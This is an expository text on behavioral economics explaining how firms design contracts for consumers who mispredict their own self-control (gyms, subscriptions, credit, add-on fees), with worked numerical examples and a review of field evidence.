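For a leisure good, the signs reverse. Suppose a private bar charges a membership fee and a price per drink. On any evening, the pleasure of a drink is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the hangover causes 0.4 of discomfort the next day, and a drink costs the bar 0.2. With β = 0.5, the drinker counts the hangover as only 0.2 in the evening. The bar's most profitable price per drink is 0.4, double its cost.

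At that price, a member drinks whenever the pleasure exceeds 0.6, which happens on 40% of evenings. A sophisticated person foresees this and would pay nothing for membership, because by the long-run standard the drinks are worth exactly what they cost her. The bar earns 0.08 on what she drinks. She drinks no more than she would if she had no present bias and the bar charged only its own cost, because the high price offsets her bias.

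A naive person expects to drink only when the pleasure exceeds 0.8, on 20% of evenings. She pays a fee of 0.02 for those evenings and then drinks twice as often as she planned. The bar earns 0.10 in total, and she ends up 0.02 worse off than if she had not joined. If the bar sold her drinks at cost, she would pay 0.08 for membership, but the bar would earn nothing on the drinks. When it raises the price above cost, it loses 0.06 in fees, most of which she would have paid for evenings when she expected to drink, and gains 0.08 from drinks, half of which she did not expect to buy.

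Mapping Ignorance's *The economic consequences of overconfidence* (2015), a summary of work by the economist Michael Grubb, has a simpler example. A customer expects to use one unit of a service but will use two. With a €2 fee and a price of €1 per unit, she expects to pay €3 but pays €4. If the firm drops the fee and charges €3 per unit, the new plan looks just as good to her because she still expects to pay €3, but she pays €6.

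The gym earns more from a naive customer because she pays in advance for visits she will not make, and the bar earns more because she buys drinks she did not plan to buy. Once she has paid the gym's fee, each visit costs the gym 0.3, so it would rather she stayed home, whereas the bar makes 0.2 on each drink and would like her to buy another. Reminding her of what she intended when she signed would reduce either business's profit, because she would visit the gym more and buy fewer drinks at the bar.

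A firm can use one contract to profit both when a customer uses less than she expected and when she uses more. *Selling to Overconfident Consumers* (Grubb, 2009) studies customers who are too sure of their forecasts, even if those forecasts are right on average. Suppose a phone customer is certain that she will use 100 minutes a month, but actually uses 50 or 150 with equal chance. A plan that includes 100 minutes for $20 and charges 40 cents for each extra minute looks to her like a $20 plan. In light months she pays for 50 minutes she doesn't use, and in heavy months she pays another $20, so her average bill is $30. This can happen even if she has no present bias. Grubb finds that this overconfidence gives both monopolists and competing firms a reason to offer an allowance followed by steep charges.

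Unforeseen habits lead to a similar pattern. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, finds that the best contract for customers who foresee their habits is an ordinary two-part tariff. For customers who don't, it is a "bargain then rip-off" contract, with a fixed fee, the first units priced below cost and later ones above marginal cost. The cheap units attract these customers and also create demand for the expensive ones. Since the customers don't expect to want many expensive units, the high price does little to deter them from signing.

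### Renewals and late fees

DellaVigna and Malmendier also find that firms selling either investment or leisure goods charge more later in the contract and make it costly to leave, because naive customers underestimate how long they will stay.

Suppose a subscription is free for a month and then renews automatically at 10 a month for a year. The customer wants only the free month. She can stop all later charges by making a phone call, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 12. With β = 1/2, she gives future effort and charges half weight. Postponing the call by a month therefore reduces the weight of the effort from 12 to 6 and adds a charge that counts as 5. She postpones, expecting to call next month. Next month she makes the same comparison, and by the end of the year she has paid 120.

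A sophisticated customer would also accept a delay of one month, but not two, because two charges count as 10. She knows she can't rely on her later selves to act quickly, so she pays at most one charge before she calls.

If cancelling takes effort k, the naive customer keeps postponing it as long as the monthly charge is below k(1 − β)/β. In this case the limit is 12, so she would call to cancel at once if the firm charged 13. The firm can raise the limit by making cancellation more tedious. With β = 1/2, each extra unit of effort lets the firm charge another unit every month.

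Johnen (2019), in *Automatic-renewal contracts with heterogeneous consumer inertia*, notes that low early prices also attract attentive customers, who take the bargain and cancel. A monopolist that cannot tell attentive from inattentive customers therefore relies less on high prices after renewal than it would if everyone were inattentive.

Late fees exploit a similar misjudgment. Suppose a borrower has β = 0.9 and owes 100 today, or 100 plus a penalty if she pays next month. She will pay late if 0.9 × (100 + penalty) is less than 100, which holds for any penalty below about 11. When she took out the loan, she expected to pay on time however small the penalty was, so she ignored it when deciding how much to borrow and from whom.

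*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) derives contracts of this form in a market with competing lenders. The basic terms are cheap but require borrowers to repay too much too early, with large penalties for falling behind. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control take the loan for its cheap terms and then pay the penalties.

However, a penalty for late repayment does not prove that anyone is naive. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, where patience varies at random, impatient borrowers get money sooner but on worse terms, even when they forecast their patience perfectly. The borrower wants the contract to give her more in the periods when she will be patient, because she will then care more about what comes later. The lender cannot observe her patience, so it offers the better terms only if she waits, which she will refuse to do when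 impatient. She wanted this contract knowing the odds, but as with the free gym visit, the terms look much the same whether or not they exploit anyone.

### When the seller cannot see who is naive

The gym can charge naive customers 0.18 and the others 0.135 only if it can tell them apart. Suppose it can't. At a fee of 0.18, only naive customers join, and the gym earns 0.09 from each. At 0.135, everyone joins, and it earns 0.045 from each. The higher fee earns more in total if more than half of the customers are naive. Advertising both fees wouldn't help, because naive customers would choose the lower one too.

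Eliaz and Spiegler show how a seller can earn more by offering a menu of contracts that differ in what happens if the customer's tastes change. In their example, a visitor arrives at a casino wanting to play a slot machine once, and would pay at most $6 to do so. After the first game, she would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a standard rate of $6 per game, and a promotion with the first game free and ten more for $49.99.

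A sophisticated visitor knows that she would play all eleven games under the promotion, so she chooses the standard rate, because at $6 a game she will stop after one. A naive visitor expects to play once whichever she chooses, so she takes the promotion for its free game and then buys the other ten. She has paid $49.99 for something worth $6 by the tastes she arrived with.

Eliaz and Spiegler call the single game in the promotion the "imaginary" action and the eleven games the "real" one. The casino's revenue depends only on the real action, but the naive visitor chooses the promotion because of the imaginary one. They call a contract exploitative if it charges more for the real action than the customer would have agreed in advance to pay.

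### A bet on the buyer's future

The promotion can be read as a bet between the casino and its visitor. At the standard rate, she pays $6 for a game worth $6 to her and breaks even. If she takes the promotion and stops after the free game, she is $6 better off than at the standard rate, and the casino is $6 worse off, ignoring its running costs. If she keeps playing, she is $43.99 worse off, judged by the tastes she arrived with, and the casino is better off by the same amount.

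If she thinks she will stop with probability q, she expects to profit from the bet when 6q is more than 43.99(1 − q), which requires q above 88%. The casino expects to profit if it thinks the probability is below 88%. If she says 95% and the casino says 5%, both sign willingly. Because the casino gains whatever she loses, they can both expect to profit only if they disagree about the probability.

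This is why Eliaz and Spiegler treat different beliefs as essential to exploitation. In a variant of their model, the customer's tastes may change after signing, but she and the seller agree on the probability. The seller's best offer is then a single contract that commits her to what she wants when she signs, and nobody is exploited. An exploitative contract is in effect a bet on whether her tastes will change, and the seller expects to profit from it because her forecast is wrong. In an earlier working paper, Spiegler and Eliaz apply the same idea to employment. An employer can offer workers a choice between a fixed wage and a share of the profits to find out which of them are optimistic.

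The casino in the example is more generous than it needs to be. A visitor who is certain she will stop would accept any discount on the first game, so the casino could charge her $5.99 for it and collect $55.98 in all. The casino needs to make the game free only for a visitor who has some doubt about herself, and the free game is just enough to persuade one who is 88% sure she will stop.

A cautious visitor might wonder why a casino gives games away. If she inferred from the offer that the casino expected her to play on, she might revise her forecast and decline. Eliaz and Spiegler have to assume that she doesn't revise it, either because she doesn't realize that the casino knows more than she does or because she believes its knowledge applies to other people. The second explanation is plausible for gamblers.

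The stakes are also limited. If the two could bet directly on her future tastes, both would want to bet without limit, but nobody can verify what she will want, only what she does. She can also stop playing at any time, so after the first game the casino can't charge more than $50 for the next ten. And she decides the outcome of the bet herself, while the casino has an incentive to influence her decision, for instance by serving her more drinks.

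The bet is even clearer when credit card companies send customers a check for accepting a free trial of a protection plan, a practice Eliaz and Spiegler describe. The customer keeps the money even if she cancels within the trial period. In the stylized version, she gets 1/2 if she cancels and pays 1/2 if she keeps the plan, which she considers worthless when she signs. She accepts if she thinks she is more likely than not to cancel. But once she has the plan, she starts to take the risks it covers seriously, and she keeps it.

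### Degrees of naivety

Most people are unsure whether they will stop. Eliaz and Spiegler measure naivety by q, the probability a person gives to her tastes staying the same when in fact they will change. Unlike someone who is partially naive in the β̂ sense, a person with q between 0 and 1 knows exactly how strong the temptation would be but is unsure whether it will come.

In one example, a credit card company has customers whose q is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each customer can spend up to 1 on the card. In advance, she thinks only the first half of that spending is fully worth having, but when the time comes she wants to spend it all. If credit costs the company 0.6 per unit, its most profitable menu has a strict card, with a prohibitive charge for spending more than half, and a flexible card.

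| | Spends half | Spends everything |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her in advance | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to her at the time | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Company's cost | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Charge on the strict card | 0.50 | Prohibitive |
| Charge on the flexible card | 0.40 | 0.90 |

On the flexible card, a customer expects to gain 0.10 if she spends half and to lose 0.15 if she spends everything. If q is the probability she assigns to spending half, she takes the flexible card when 0.10q ≥ 0.15(1 − q), which means q is at least 0.6. The other 60% of customers take the strict card and pay 0.10 more for the same spending, to guard against spending everything.

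The company earns 0.20 on each strict card and 0.30 on each flexible one, because everyone who takes the flexible card spends the full amount. A customer with her new tastes is equally well off at either level of spending, so a tiny discount is enough to make her spend it all. The naive customer loses 0.15, but the company earns only 0.10 more than on a strict card. The other 0.05 is wasted, because the second half of the credit costs 0.30 to provide and was worth only 0.25 to her in advance. At the gym, by contrast, the whole loss went to the firm as profit, because naive and sophisticated members made the same visits.

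By the tastes she has when she spends, however, the flexible card leaves her with 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10, while the strict card would leave her with nothing. Eliaz and Spiegler note that naivety can raise a customer's welfare by this measure, but they judge welfare by her earlier tastes, as the long-run standard does here. The Pareto standard would not rank the flexible card below the strict one, even though they call the flexible card exploitative.

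Serving cautious customers does not reduce what the company can earn from naive ones. In ordinary price discrimination, an airline must make its cheap seats less comfortable or its expensive ones a better deal to keep business travelers from buying the cheap ones. The card company needs no such adjustment. The strict card leads to the same spending whether or not a customer's tastes change, and its net value to her is exactly 0 by her advance tastes, so a naive customer finds it no more attractive than having no card. The company can therefore offer it to everyone. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that, whenever there is any gain from trade with fully sophisticated customers, the best menu serves everybody, and some customers always choose the commitment contract.

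They also find that whether the menu includes an exploitative contract depends only on tastes and costs, not on the mix of customers. Even if the most naive customers are rare, the seller can add a contract that only they will choose, without losing profit on the others.

### When deeper exploitation teaches the customer

The analysis so far takes people's foresight as given. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, let customers improve it, for example by thinking a contract through or paying an adviser. Each customer starts out fully naive and can become fully sophisticated at some personal cost. She does so if that cost is less than what she would lose by staying naive. The seller therefore faces a tradeoff, because when a contract takes more from each naive customer, fewer customers stay naive.

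In the credit card example, if all the naive customers were certain of their restraint and could not learn, the company would charge them 0.50 for spending half and 1.00 for spending everything. They would spend everything, which was worth 0.75 to them in advance, and lose 0.25. Now suppose they can learn, at costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. If the contract takes x from each naive customer who doesn't learn, a share 4x of them will learn. The company makes an extra profit of 0.8x on each of the others, since a fifth of the loss is waste. Its average extra profit per naive customer, (1 − 4x) × 0.8x, is largest at x = 0.125. Half of the naive customers then learn, and the rest lose 0.125 each instead of 0.25.

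Balzer and Young prove that when naive customers might learn, a monopolist never exploits them more deeply than it otherwise would, but still exploits them to some degree. A little exploitation is always profitable because at first it alerts almost no one.

The weak point is the customer's decision to learn, because she has to weigh the benefit of correcting a mistake she does not know she is making. Balzer and Young answer that she may know she is prone to such mistakes without knowing whether she is making one now. They also suggest that the model may summarize a longer process, in which costly mistakes are the ones people learn from. That second reading suits a phone plan, which is billed monthly, much better than a mortgage that someone signs once in twenty years.

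## Why competition may not protect naive buyers

The gym in the previous section had no rivals. If a second gym opened, the two would undercut each other until the fee just covered the cost of the visits members actually make, which is 0.3 × 30% = 0.09. A naive member would then pay 0.09 for visits worth 0.135 by the long-run standard. She would still overestimate her visits, but she would lose nothing by it and would come out 0.045 ahead, like a member with no present bias.

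Some economists expect competition to remove the error as well. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that if firms sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for supplies, a rival can charge fair prices for both, tell buyers what they would spend in total, and win their business. Buyers might also infer that a firm that hides a price is probably charging a high one.

### The hidden add-on

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows how competing firms can keep exploiting naive buyers even when advertising is free. In its model, firms sell a main product and an add-on, such as a printer and its ink, or a bank account and its penalty fees. Each firm sets both prices and decides whether to hide the add-on's price. Sophisticated buyers expect a hidden price to be high and can make an effort in advance to avoid the add-on.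 Naive buyers compare only the main prices and pay for the add-on later.

Suppose half of buyers are naive, and a firm can charge at most 20 for the add-on, which costs nothing to supply. Avoiding the add-on takes effort worth 8. A firm that charges 8 sells the add-on to everyone and earns 8 per customer. A firm that charges 20 sells it only to the naive half, but earns an average of 10 per customer. Competition forces firms to give this money back through the main price, which falls to 10 below cost.

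| | Main price, relative to cost | Add-on or effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Sophisticated buyer | −10 | 8 | −2 |
| Customer of an honest rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a rival advertises that its main product sells at cost, that its add-on is free, and that everyone else's add-on costs 20. Naive buyers who understand the advertisement become sophisticated. They could pay 0 at the rival, but they stay with their current firm because they come out 2 ahead there by avoiding the add-on. The rival has taught them how to take advantage of its competitors and gained no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

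In general, if α is the share of naive buyers, p̄ the highest possible add-on price and e the effort of avoiding it, hiding can survive when

α > e/p̄

Here the threshold is 8/20, or 40%. If only 30% of buyers were naive, a firm that hid its add-on price could afford to discount the main product by only 6. A sophisticated buyer would then pay 8 − 6 = 2 in total, so she would switch to an honest rival charging 0. Firms would instead advertise an add-on price of 8 and sell the main product at 8 below cost, so everyone would pay 0 in total.

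The firms in this example make no profit. Of the 10 that each naive buyer loses, 2 goes to a sophisticated buyer and 8 offsets the effort that buyer wastes avoiding the charge. If every buyer were naive, the main price would fall by the full 20 and nobody would lose. Naive buyers lose because they share the discount with people who avoid the charge that pays for it. A firm would gladly get rid of its sophisticated customers, but raising the main price to drive them away would drive away the naive ones too.

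A campaign to educate buyers can therefore hurt the people it misses. If the naive share falls from 50% to 45%, the discount shrinks from 10 to 9, so each remaining naive buyer loses 11. More people also waste effort avoiding the add-on. An honest rival can compete only when the naive share drops below 40%.

### How long a hidden charge can last

Buyers may also learn from the charge itself. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to add-ons that people face repeatedly. Suppose the charge of 20 comes up every month for a year and avoiding it costs 8 each time. If naive customers take ten months to learn to avoid it, they pay 200 in charges, and firms can discount the main product by 100. A sophisticated customer spends 96 avoiding the charge, which is less than the discount, so firms can keep hiding it. If naive customers learn after nine months, the discount is only 90, and the sophisticated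 customer prefers an honest firm.

Customers will probably notice a monthly fee within ten months, but new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect each fee to start out hidden and expensive and later become visible and cheap.

They also point out that educating buyers could drive some of them out of the market. Someone who prints ten pages a day at 10 cents a page spends $1,460 in four years, and if she knew this, she might not buy a $50 printer from any company. That gives printer makers even less reason to tell her. A consumer magazine has more reason to tell her, but its own incentives can interfere. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active trading, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

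The naive buyers in the main model do not think about the add-on at all, which is a different mistake from misjudging their own patience. Gabaix and Laibson say the results are the same if buyers know about the charge but underestimate how often they will incur it, as people do with credit card interest.

### The loan that looks cheap

In the add-on model, competition fails to protect naive buyers because sophisticated buyers can benefit from the pricing that traps them. Heidhues and Kőszegi, in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (2010), show that naive borrowers can lose even when lenders know which borrowers are naive and sophisticated borrowers get a separate loan.

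A borrower takes out a loan today and can repay it over two later periods. Suppose what she buys with the loan is worth the amount she borrows, and repaying x in one period imposes a burden of x²/200. Two payments of 100 then impose a burden of 50 each, while one payment of 200 imposes a burden of 200. Today she gives both periods equal weight, but when the first payment comes due, her present bias of β = 1/2 makes her give the second payment half the weight of the first. Lenders pay no interest on the funds they lend, and they compete until they just break even.

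The best loan for her is 200, repaid in two installments of 100, for a net gain of 100. A sophisticated borrower gets this loan, with no option to change the repayment schedule.

A borrower who overestimates her patience gets a different offer. She can borrow 300 and repay it with a single early payment of 173, or she can pay 100 early and 200 later, which means deferring 73 at a penalty of 127.

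| Borrower | Borrows | Expects to repay | Repays | Gain she expects | Actual gain (long-run standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 200 | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Naive or partially naive | 300 | 173, then 0 | 100, then 200 | 150 | 50 |

When the first payment comes due, settling the debt is a burden of 150. Deferring is a burden of 50 now and 200 later, but she gives the later burden only half its weight, so she counts the total as 50 + 100 = 150. The lender has set the terms so that she is indifferent, and any small added incentive would make her defer.

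A small forecasting error can be expensive. If the borrower expects her β to be 0.51 instead of 0.50, she predicts that deferring would feel like a burden of 50 + 102 = 152, which is more than 150, so she is sure she will settle early. Her error of 0.01 in forecasting β makes her forecast of what she will repay wrong by 127. A fully naive borrower gets the same contract and loses the same amount.

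The loss also depends on how strong her present bias is. In this example it is 50(1/β − 1)², which is 50 when β is 0.5 but only about 0.6 when β is 0.9. Someone who is nearly time-consistent loses little from these contracts, even if she is completely naive.

An honest lender who offers the sophisticated borrower's loan cannot attract the naive borrower, because she expects to gain 150 from the trap and only 100 from the honest loan. If the lender explained the trap, she would take the honest loan, but the lender would gain nothing because competition has already pushed the profit on that loan to zero. Balzer and Young make the same point about their model, in which competing firms earn nothing from either kind of customer and so gain nothing by turning one kind into the other.

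Subsidies reappear if lenders know how borrowers expect to behave but don't know their true β. Sophisticated and naive borrowers with the same expectations then sign the same contract. The lender loses money on the sophisticated borrowers, who repay early, and recovers it from the penalties that naive borrowers pay. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that all of these borrowers would oppose a ban on such contracts, because each expects to repay early.

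### What limits on penalties do

Heidhues and Kőszegi propose that lenders should have to let borrowers defer any amount at a single interest rate. In the example, suppose the borrower owes 2 units later for every unit she defers. If her β is 1/2, this rate cancels out her present bias, and she repays a loan of 200 with 100 in each period. If she expects her β to be 0.51, she predicts that she will repay about 101 and then 99. Her forecast of the total is now off by less than 1 instead of 127, so she has little reason to borrow too much.

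This rule provably helps slightly naive borrowers. Very naive borrowers may still make large errors under it, although in this example even a fully naive borrower's gain rises from 50 to about 98.

An interest rate cap is less well targeted. If lenders had to let borrowers defer payment without interest, the fully naive borrower would gain about 89, but the sophisticated one would gain only 90 instead of 100, because she needs the interest to keep her from deferring. Limits on penalties can also make sophisticated borrowers worse off when they share a contract with naive ones, because they lose part of their subsidy. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that total welfare still rises if the naive borrowers are not too naive.

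American rules have moved in this direction. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 stopped card companies from charging interest on the part of a balance that a customer had paid within the grace period, and required late fees to be proportional to the violation. Opponents warned that lenders would offer less credit. The model also predicts this, but in the model less credit helps naive borrowers, who were borrowing 300 when 200 was best for them.

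### Long contracts

In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They extend the credit model from three periods to any number and find that the loss from present bias disappears as the contract gets longer.

The naive saver from the earlier example has 12 units of food to eat over three periods, with β = 1/2. If her enjoyment in each period is the square root of what she eats, on her own she eats 8, then 3.2, then 0.8. By the long-run standard she should eat 4 in each period, and her mistakes are as bad for her as losing 15.6% of her food.

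Now companies compete to manage her 12 units. The winning contract gives her 5.33 in the first period. In the second, she can either eat nothing and receive 33.3 in the third, or eat another 5.33 and receive 1.33 in the third. The company could not provide 33.3 units to a customer who brought only 12, but it knows she will not wait for them. She expects to wait, so she accepts less in the first period than she would have given herself.

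The contract improves her consumption because two distortions cancel. If F is the size of the feast and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are what she really eats, she judges the contract in the first period by √c₁ + ½√F. To make her give up the feast in the second period, the company must offer her something she likes as much at that moment, so √c₂ + ½√c₃ = ½√F. Putting the two together, the company ends up maximising

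√c₁ + √c₂ + ½√c₃

She now gives the second period full weight and undervalues only the last. With more periods, she puts off the sacrifice each time and still undervalues only the last. With four units per period, the loss is equivalent to 7.4% of her food over three periods, 2% over twelve and 0.4% over sixty.

This happens only because she is wrong about herself. A sophisticated saver would commit to 8, 2 and 2, since she gives the first period extra weight and nobody can attract her by promising consumption she will never get. Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that in a long enough contract, learning about her own present bias would make a naive customer worse off. The right to leave such a contract at any time would not help her either, although it can help in a short contract by limiting how much she can borrow.

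They find that the waste also disappears when a single firm has all the bargaining power, but the firm then keeps the gains. The customer ends up worse off than if she had never signed, so she is still exploited in the sense used here.

### When the good result fails

The company must know how strong the customer's present bias is. If it offers the feast to someone more patient than it thinks, she will eat nothing in the second period and then collect 33.3 units from a company that received 12. To guard against such customers, companies have to offer worse contracts to more biased people, who then save too little however long the contract runs. The company does not need to know how naive a customer is, because everyone who overestimates her patience gets the same contract.

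This condition is hard for a lender to meet. A borrower's repayment history is some evidence of her patience, but she may have paid late because she lost her job, and a new borrower may have no history. The better a firm can measure present bias, the closer it comes to meeting the condition.

The customer must also be unable to deal with other firms at the same time. In the example, she expects to consume very little in the second period and a lot in the third, so she would want to borrow against her third-period consumption from someone else. Gottlieb and Zhang show that when customers can do this, companies can't offer such high third-period consumption, and she consumes 8, 3.2 and 0.8 in the three periods, as she would on her own. Health and car insurance are usually exclusive because two insurers will not pay for the same loss, but credit cards are not exclusive, and naive present bias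 seems to do the most harm in the credit market.

The result also reverses for unpleasant tasks. Suppose a naive worker agrees to do 12 hours of work over three days, and the burden of each day's work rises with the square of the hours. Working 4 hours a day would be best. The contract instead lets her put off more work each day, believing she will finish tomorrow, and she works 1.7, 3.4 and 6.9 hours. A sophisticated worker would work 2.4, 4.8 and 4.8 hours. A longer contract does not fix this, because each day she treats the next day's effort as only half as bad as today's.

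More recent theory narrows the result further. Chatterjee and Garrett find that consumption remains inefficiently late in long contracts by their own correct-beliefs standard. They also cite work by the economists Alessandro Citanna and Paolo Siconolfi in which the customer is uncertain about her future self-control and the loss may persist even in the long run.

So the optimistic result fits a long, exclusive contract for consumption with a firm that knows its customer well, but it does not fit as well when someone has four credit cards and no exclusive contract with any one lender.

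### When competition deepens the trap

In the models described so far, competition at worst fails to help customers. Balzer and Young (2026) show that it can leave them worse off than a monopoly would if they are able to learn, with some effort, to predict how their preferences will change. A monopolist limits its exploitation to keep them from learning, as described earlier, but competing firms cannot.

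Suppose that when visitors to a slot-machine hall plan their evening, they see no value in playing. Once inside, each will pay up to 1 per game for ten games, and each game costs the hall 0.50. Three quarters of visitors could learn to foresee this change at a cost of 3.10, and the rest could never learn.

A monopolist closes the machines after three games because it earns more that way than by selling all ten. If it sold all ten, each naive visitor would stand to lose 10, so three quarters of them would learn and stay away. It would earn 5 from each of the rest, or 1.25 per potential visitor. When it stops at three, each visitor loses only 3, so nobody bothers to learn, and it earns 1.50 from each potential visitor.

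Now suppose two halls compete. Each can attract visitors with a cash gift for coming in, paid for by the games they will play. A hall that sells each visitor ten games can afford a gift of 5, but one that stops at three can afford only 1.50. Visitors who expect not to play choose the bigger gift, then spend 10 on games and leave 5 poorer. Because of this larger loss, anyone who can learn for 3.10 now does so. The average loss, including the cost of learning, rises from 3 to about 3.58.

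The gentler hall loses its customers because they don't expect to need its restraint. Competition still returns the profits to customers, but in this case the games are worth nothing to them in advance, so no real benefit offsets the harm of the deeper trap. Balzer and Young suggest that competition is safer in markets for investment goods such as fitness, where the product is worth having and people use too little of it.

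In the credit card example from the previous section, competition would cut the naive customer's loss relative to a sophisticated customer from 0.125 to 0.05. The extra spending is almost worth its cost to her, so little harm remains once competition removes the company's profit.

The slot-machine example also shows how a regulator could misread the effects of competition. After the second hall opens, the share of naive visitors drops from 100% to 25% because naivety has become more expensive and visitors are paying to protect themselves from it. A regulator could mistake this drop for a sign that the halls had started to educate the public.

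## What field evidence shows about profits from naive customers

The models so far show how a firm could profit from customers who misjudge their own future behavior. To show that a real firm does so, researchers need evidence that its customers mispredict what they will do and that the firm earns more as a result. Whether the firm designed its terms for that purpose is a separate question. For example, a gym can profit from members who rarely come even if they expected to come rarely. If they did overestimate how often they would come, the gym may still have copied its prices from a competitor rather than set them to exploit that mistake.

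### Paying not to go to the gym

The best-known evidence comes from DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). They used records of the payments and daily visits of 7,752 members at three New England health clubs over about three years. At the two more expensive clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 a month before any employer subsidy and renewed automatically until the member canceled in person or in writing. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after twelve months. Anyone could buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

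Employers paid part of the fee for many members, so DellaVigna and Malmendier focus on 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75 a month and came 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by buying passes for the same visits. Over a whole membership, the average member spent $1,423, $614 more than passes would have cost.

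Members were also slow to leave. An average of 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, costing her $187, and one member in five waited at least four months. Monthly members pay extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months (about 47% against 40%, after adjusting for age, sex and similar factors). By the 27th month, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Annual members paid no more on average than they would have for passes, partly because their contract ended unless they renewed it.

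The clubs' records contain no forecasts, so DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. Their average answer was 9.5 times, while the New England members averaged 4.17 visits a month. Someone who went 9.5 times would save money by paying $80 a month instead of $10 a visit. But the forecasts and attendance records come from different people, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of each person's forecast with their own attendance.

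### Sales pressure, flat fees and other explanations

A member may pay $17 a visit without having misjudged herself. In the theory of gym pricing, a sophisticated person may pay a high fee because free visits help her to go. Another person may just dislike paying each time. The table covers six of the nine explanations that DellaVigna and Malmendier check against their findings.

| Explanation | Overpaying per visit | Expecting too many visits | Slow cancellation | Monthly members staying longer than annual ones |
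|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated present bias | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forgetfulness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sales pressure | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Naive present bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimating one's future efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sophisticated present bias cannot explain such long delays. Suppose canceling would save a member $1 a day, and she would pay about $15 to avoid the effort of canceling. If she is sophisticated, she delays for about 5 days when her β is 0.8, and for less than 15 days even when it is 0.5. A naive member with a β of 0.7 delays for more than 60 days, as the real members did. This explanation works only if the effort of canceling varies little from day to day. If it varied a lot, even a naive member would soon reach an easy day and cancel.

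A preference for flat fees probably explains part of the overpayment. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go to the gym five times a month, and to choose between paying $70 a month and buying passes at $10 a visit. Thirty chose the passes, and 18 chose the monthly fee even though it would cost them $20 more a month. But this preference cannot explain why monthly members stayed longer than annual members, who also paid a flat fee.

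Sales pressure is harder to rule out. A member on an $80 contract who comes fewer than eight times a month brings in more money than she would by buying passes, so the staff have a reason to push the contract. One health insurer told its customers that they could pay $6 a visit or get 20% off a flat-rate contract. The 1,566 who took the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit on average, so they did not overpay for lack of information about the alternative. A salesperson at the front desk could still have persuaded them, but that would not explain why people in a shopping mall expected to exercise so often.

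Two explanations remain that fit all the findings, both involving misprediction, and the data cannot distinguish between them. Members may overestimate their future self-control, or they may have no present bias but overestimate how efficiently they will handle chores such as exercise and paperwork. Members who paid more per visit also tended to take longer to cancel, which suggests a common cause, although the correlation was only about 0.19.

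The clubs earned more from these members than they would have by selling them passes, but the $614 does not measure what the clubs earned from misprediction. Some members would have chosen the flat fee even with an accurate forecast, as the 18 people in the mall did. Others would not have joined at all, and the clubs would have lost all $1,423.

The evidence that firms design contracts to exploit naive customers is even weaker. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 clubs around Boston and found that 87 offered a monthly contract with automatic renewal and no charge per visit. This fits their theory of naive customers, but free visits can suit sophisticated customers too, and the records don't show what the owners intended. The clubs in the study also sold passes and an annual contract that expired automatically, either of which would have protected a member who rarely came.

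### When the card expires

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured how much sellers make from people who do not get around to canceling. They used records from a large US payment card network to study ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspaper subscriptions. These subscriptions normally continue until the customer cancels, but when a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscription usually ends unless she gives the service her new card details.

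In the two months around a card's replacement, the services lost about 8% of their original subscribers per month, compared with 2% in other months. People's spending on groceries and gas with the new card soon returned to its old level, which suggests that they hadn't simply moved their subscriptions to another card.

Einav and colleagues turned this jump into a revenue figure by modeling what subscribers do in ordinary months. In one version, a subscriber thinks about canceling only in some months, and in those months she cancels if the service is no longer worth its price to her. The estimated chance that she thinks about it in a given month averages 18%, or about once every five or six months. This inattention raises revenue by an average of 87% compared with what it would be if everyone decided every month. In a second version, subscribers think about canceling every month but find it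 a nuisance, and the increase is 120%.

The effect varies widely between services. In the inattention version, revenue rises by only 14% at one service, where subscribers stay for 23.8 months instead of 20.4. It rises by 230% at another, where they stay for 14.2 months instead of 3.9, so about 70% of that service's revenue comes from inattention. The effect is also larger for the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that Einav and colleagues treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

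Some of the lost subscribers had wanted to stay. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months of data, but the revenue calculation assumes that no one who leaves returns. It also holds prices and the number of sign-ups fixed. Despite these limitations, the study gives strong evidence that sellers profit from inertia. A Danish government study that Einav and colleagues cite also supports this, finding that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel if their payment failed.

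But subscribers may have predicted their own inertia. The card records begin when a person subscribes, so we cannot tell from them whether she expected to forget about the subscription and accepted that when she signed up. Einav and colleagues also cite a consumer survey in which almost 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. That mistake is about current spending rather than future behavior, though it may lead to bad forecasts. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but adds that how bad this is depends on why they do not cancel.

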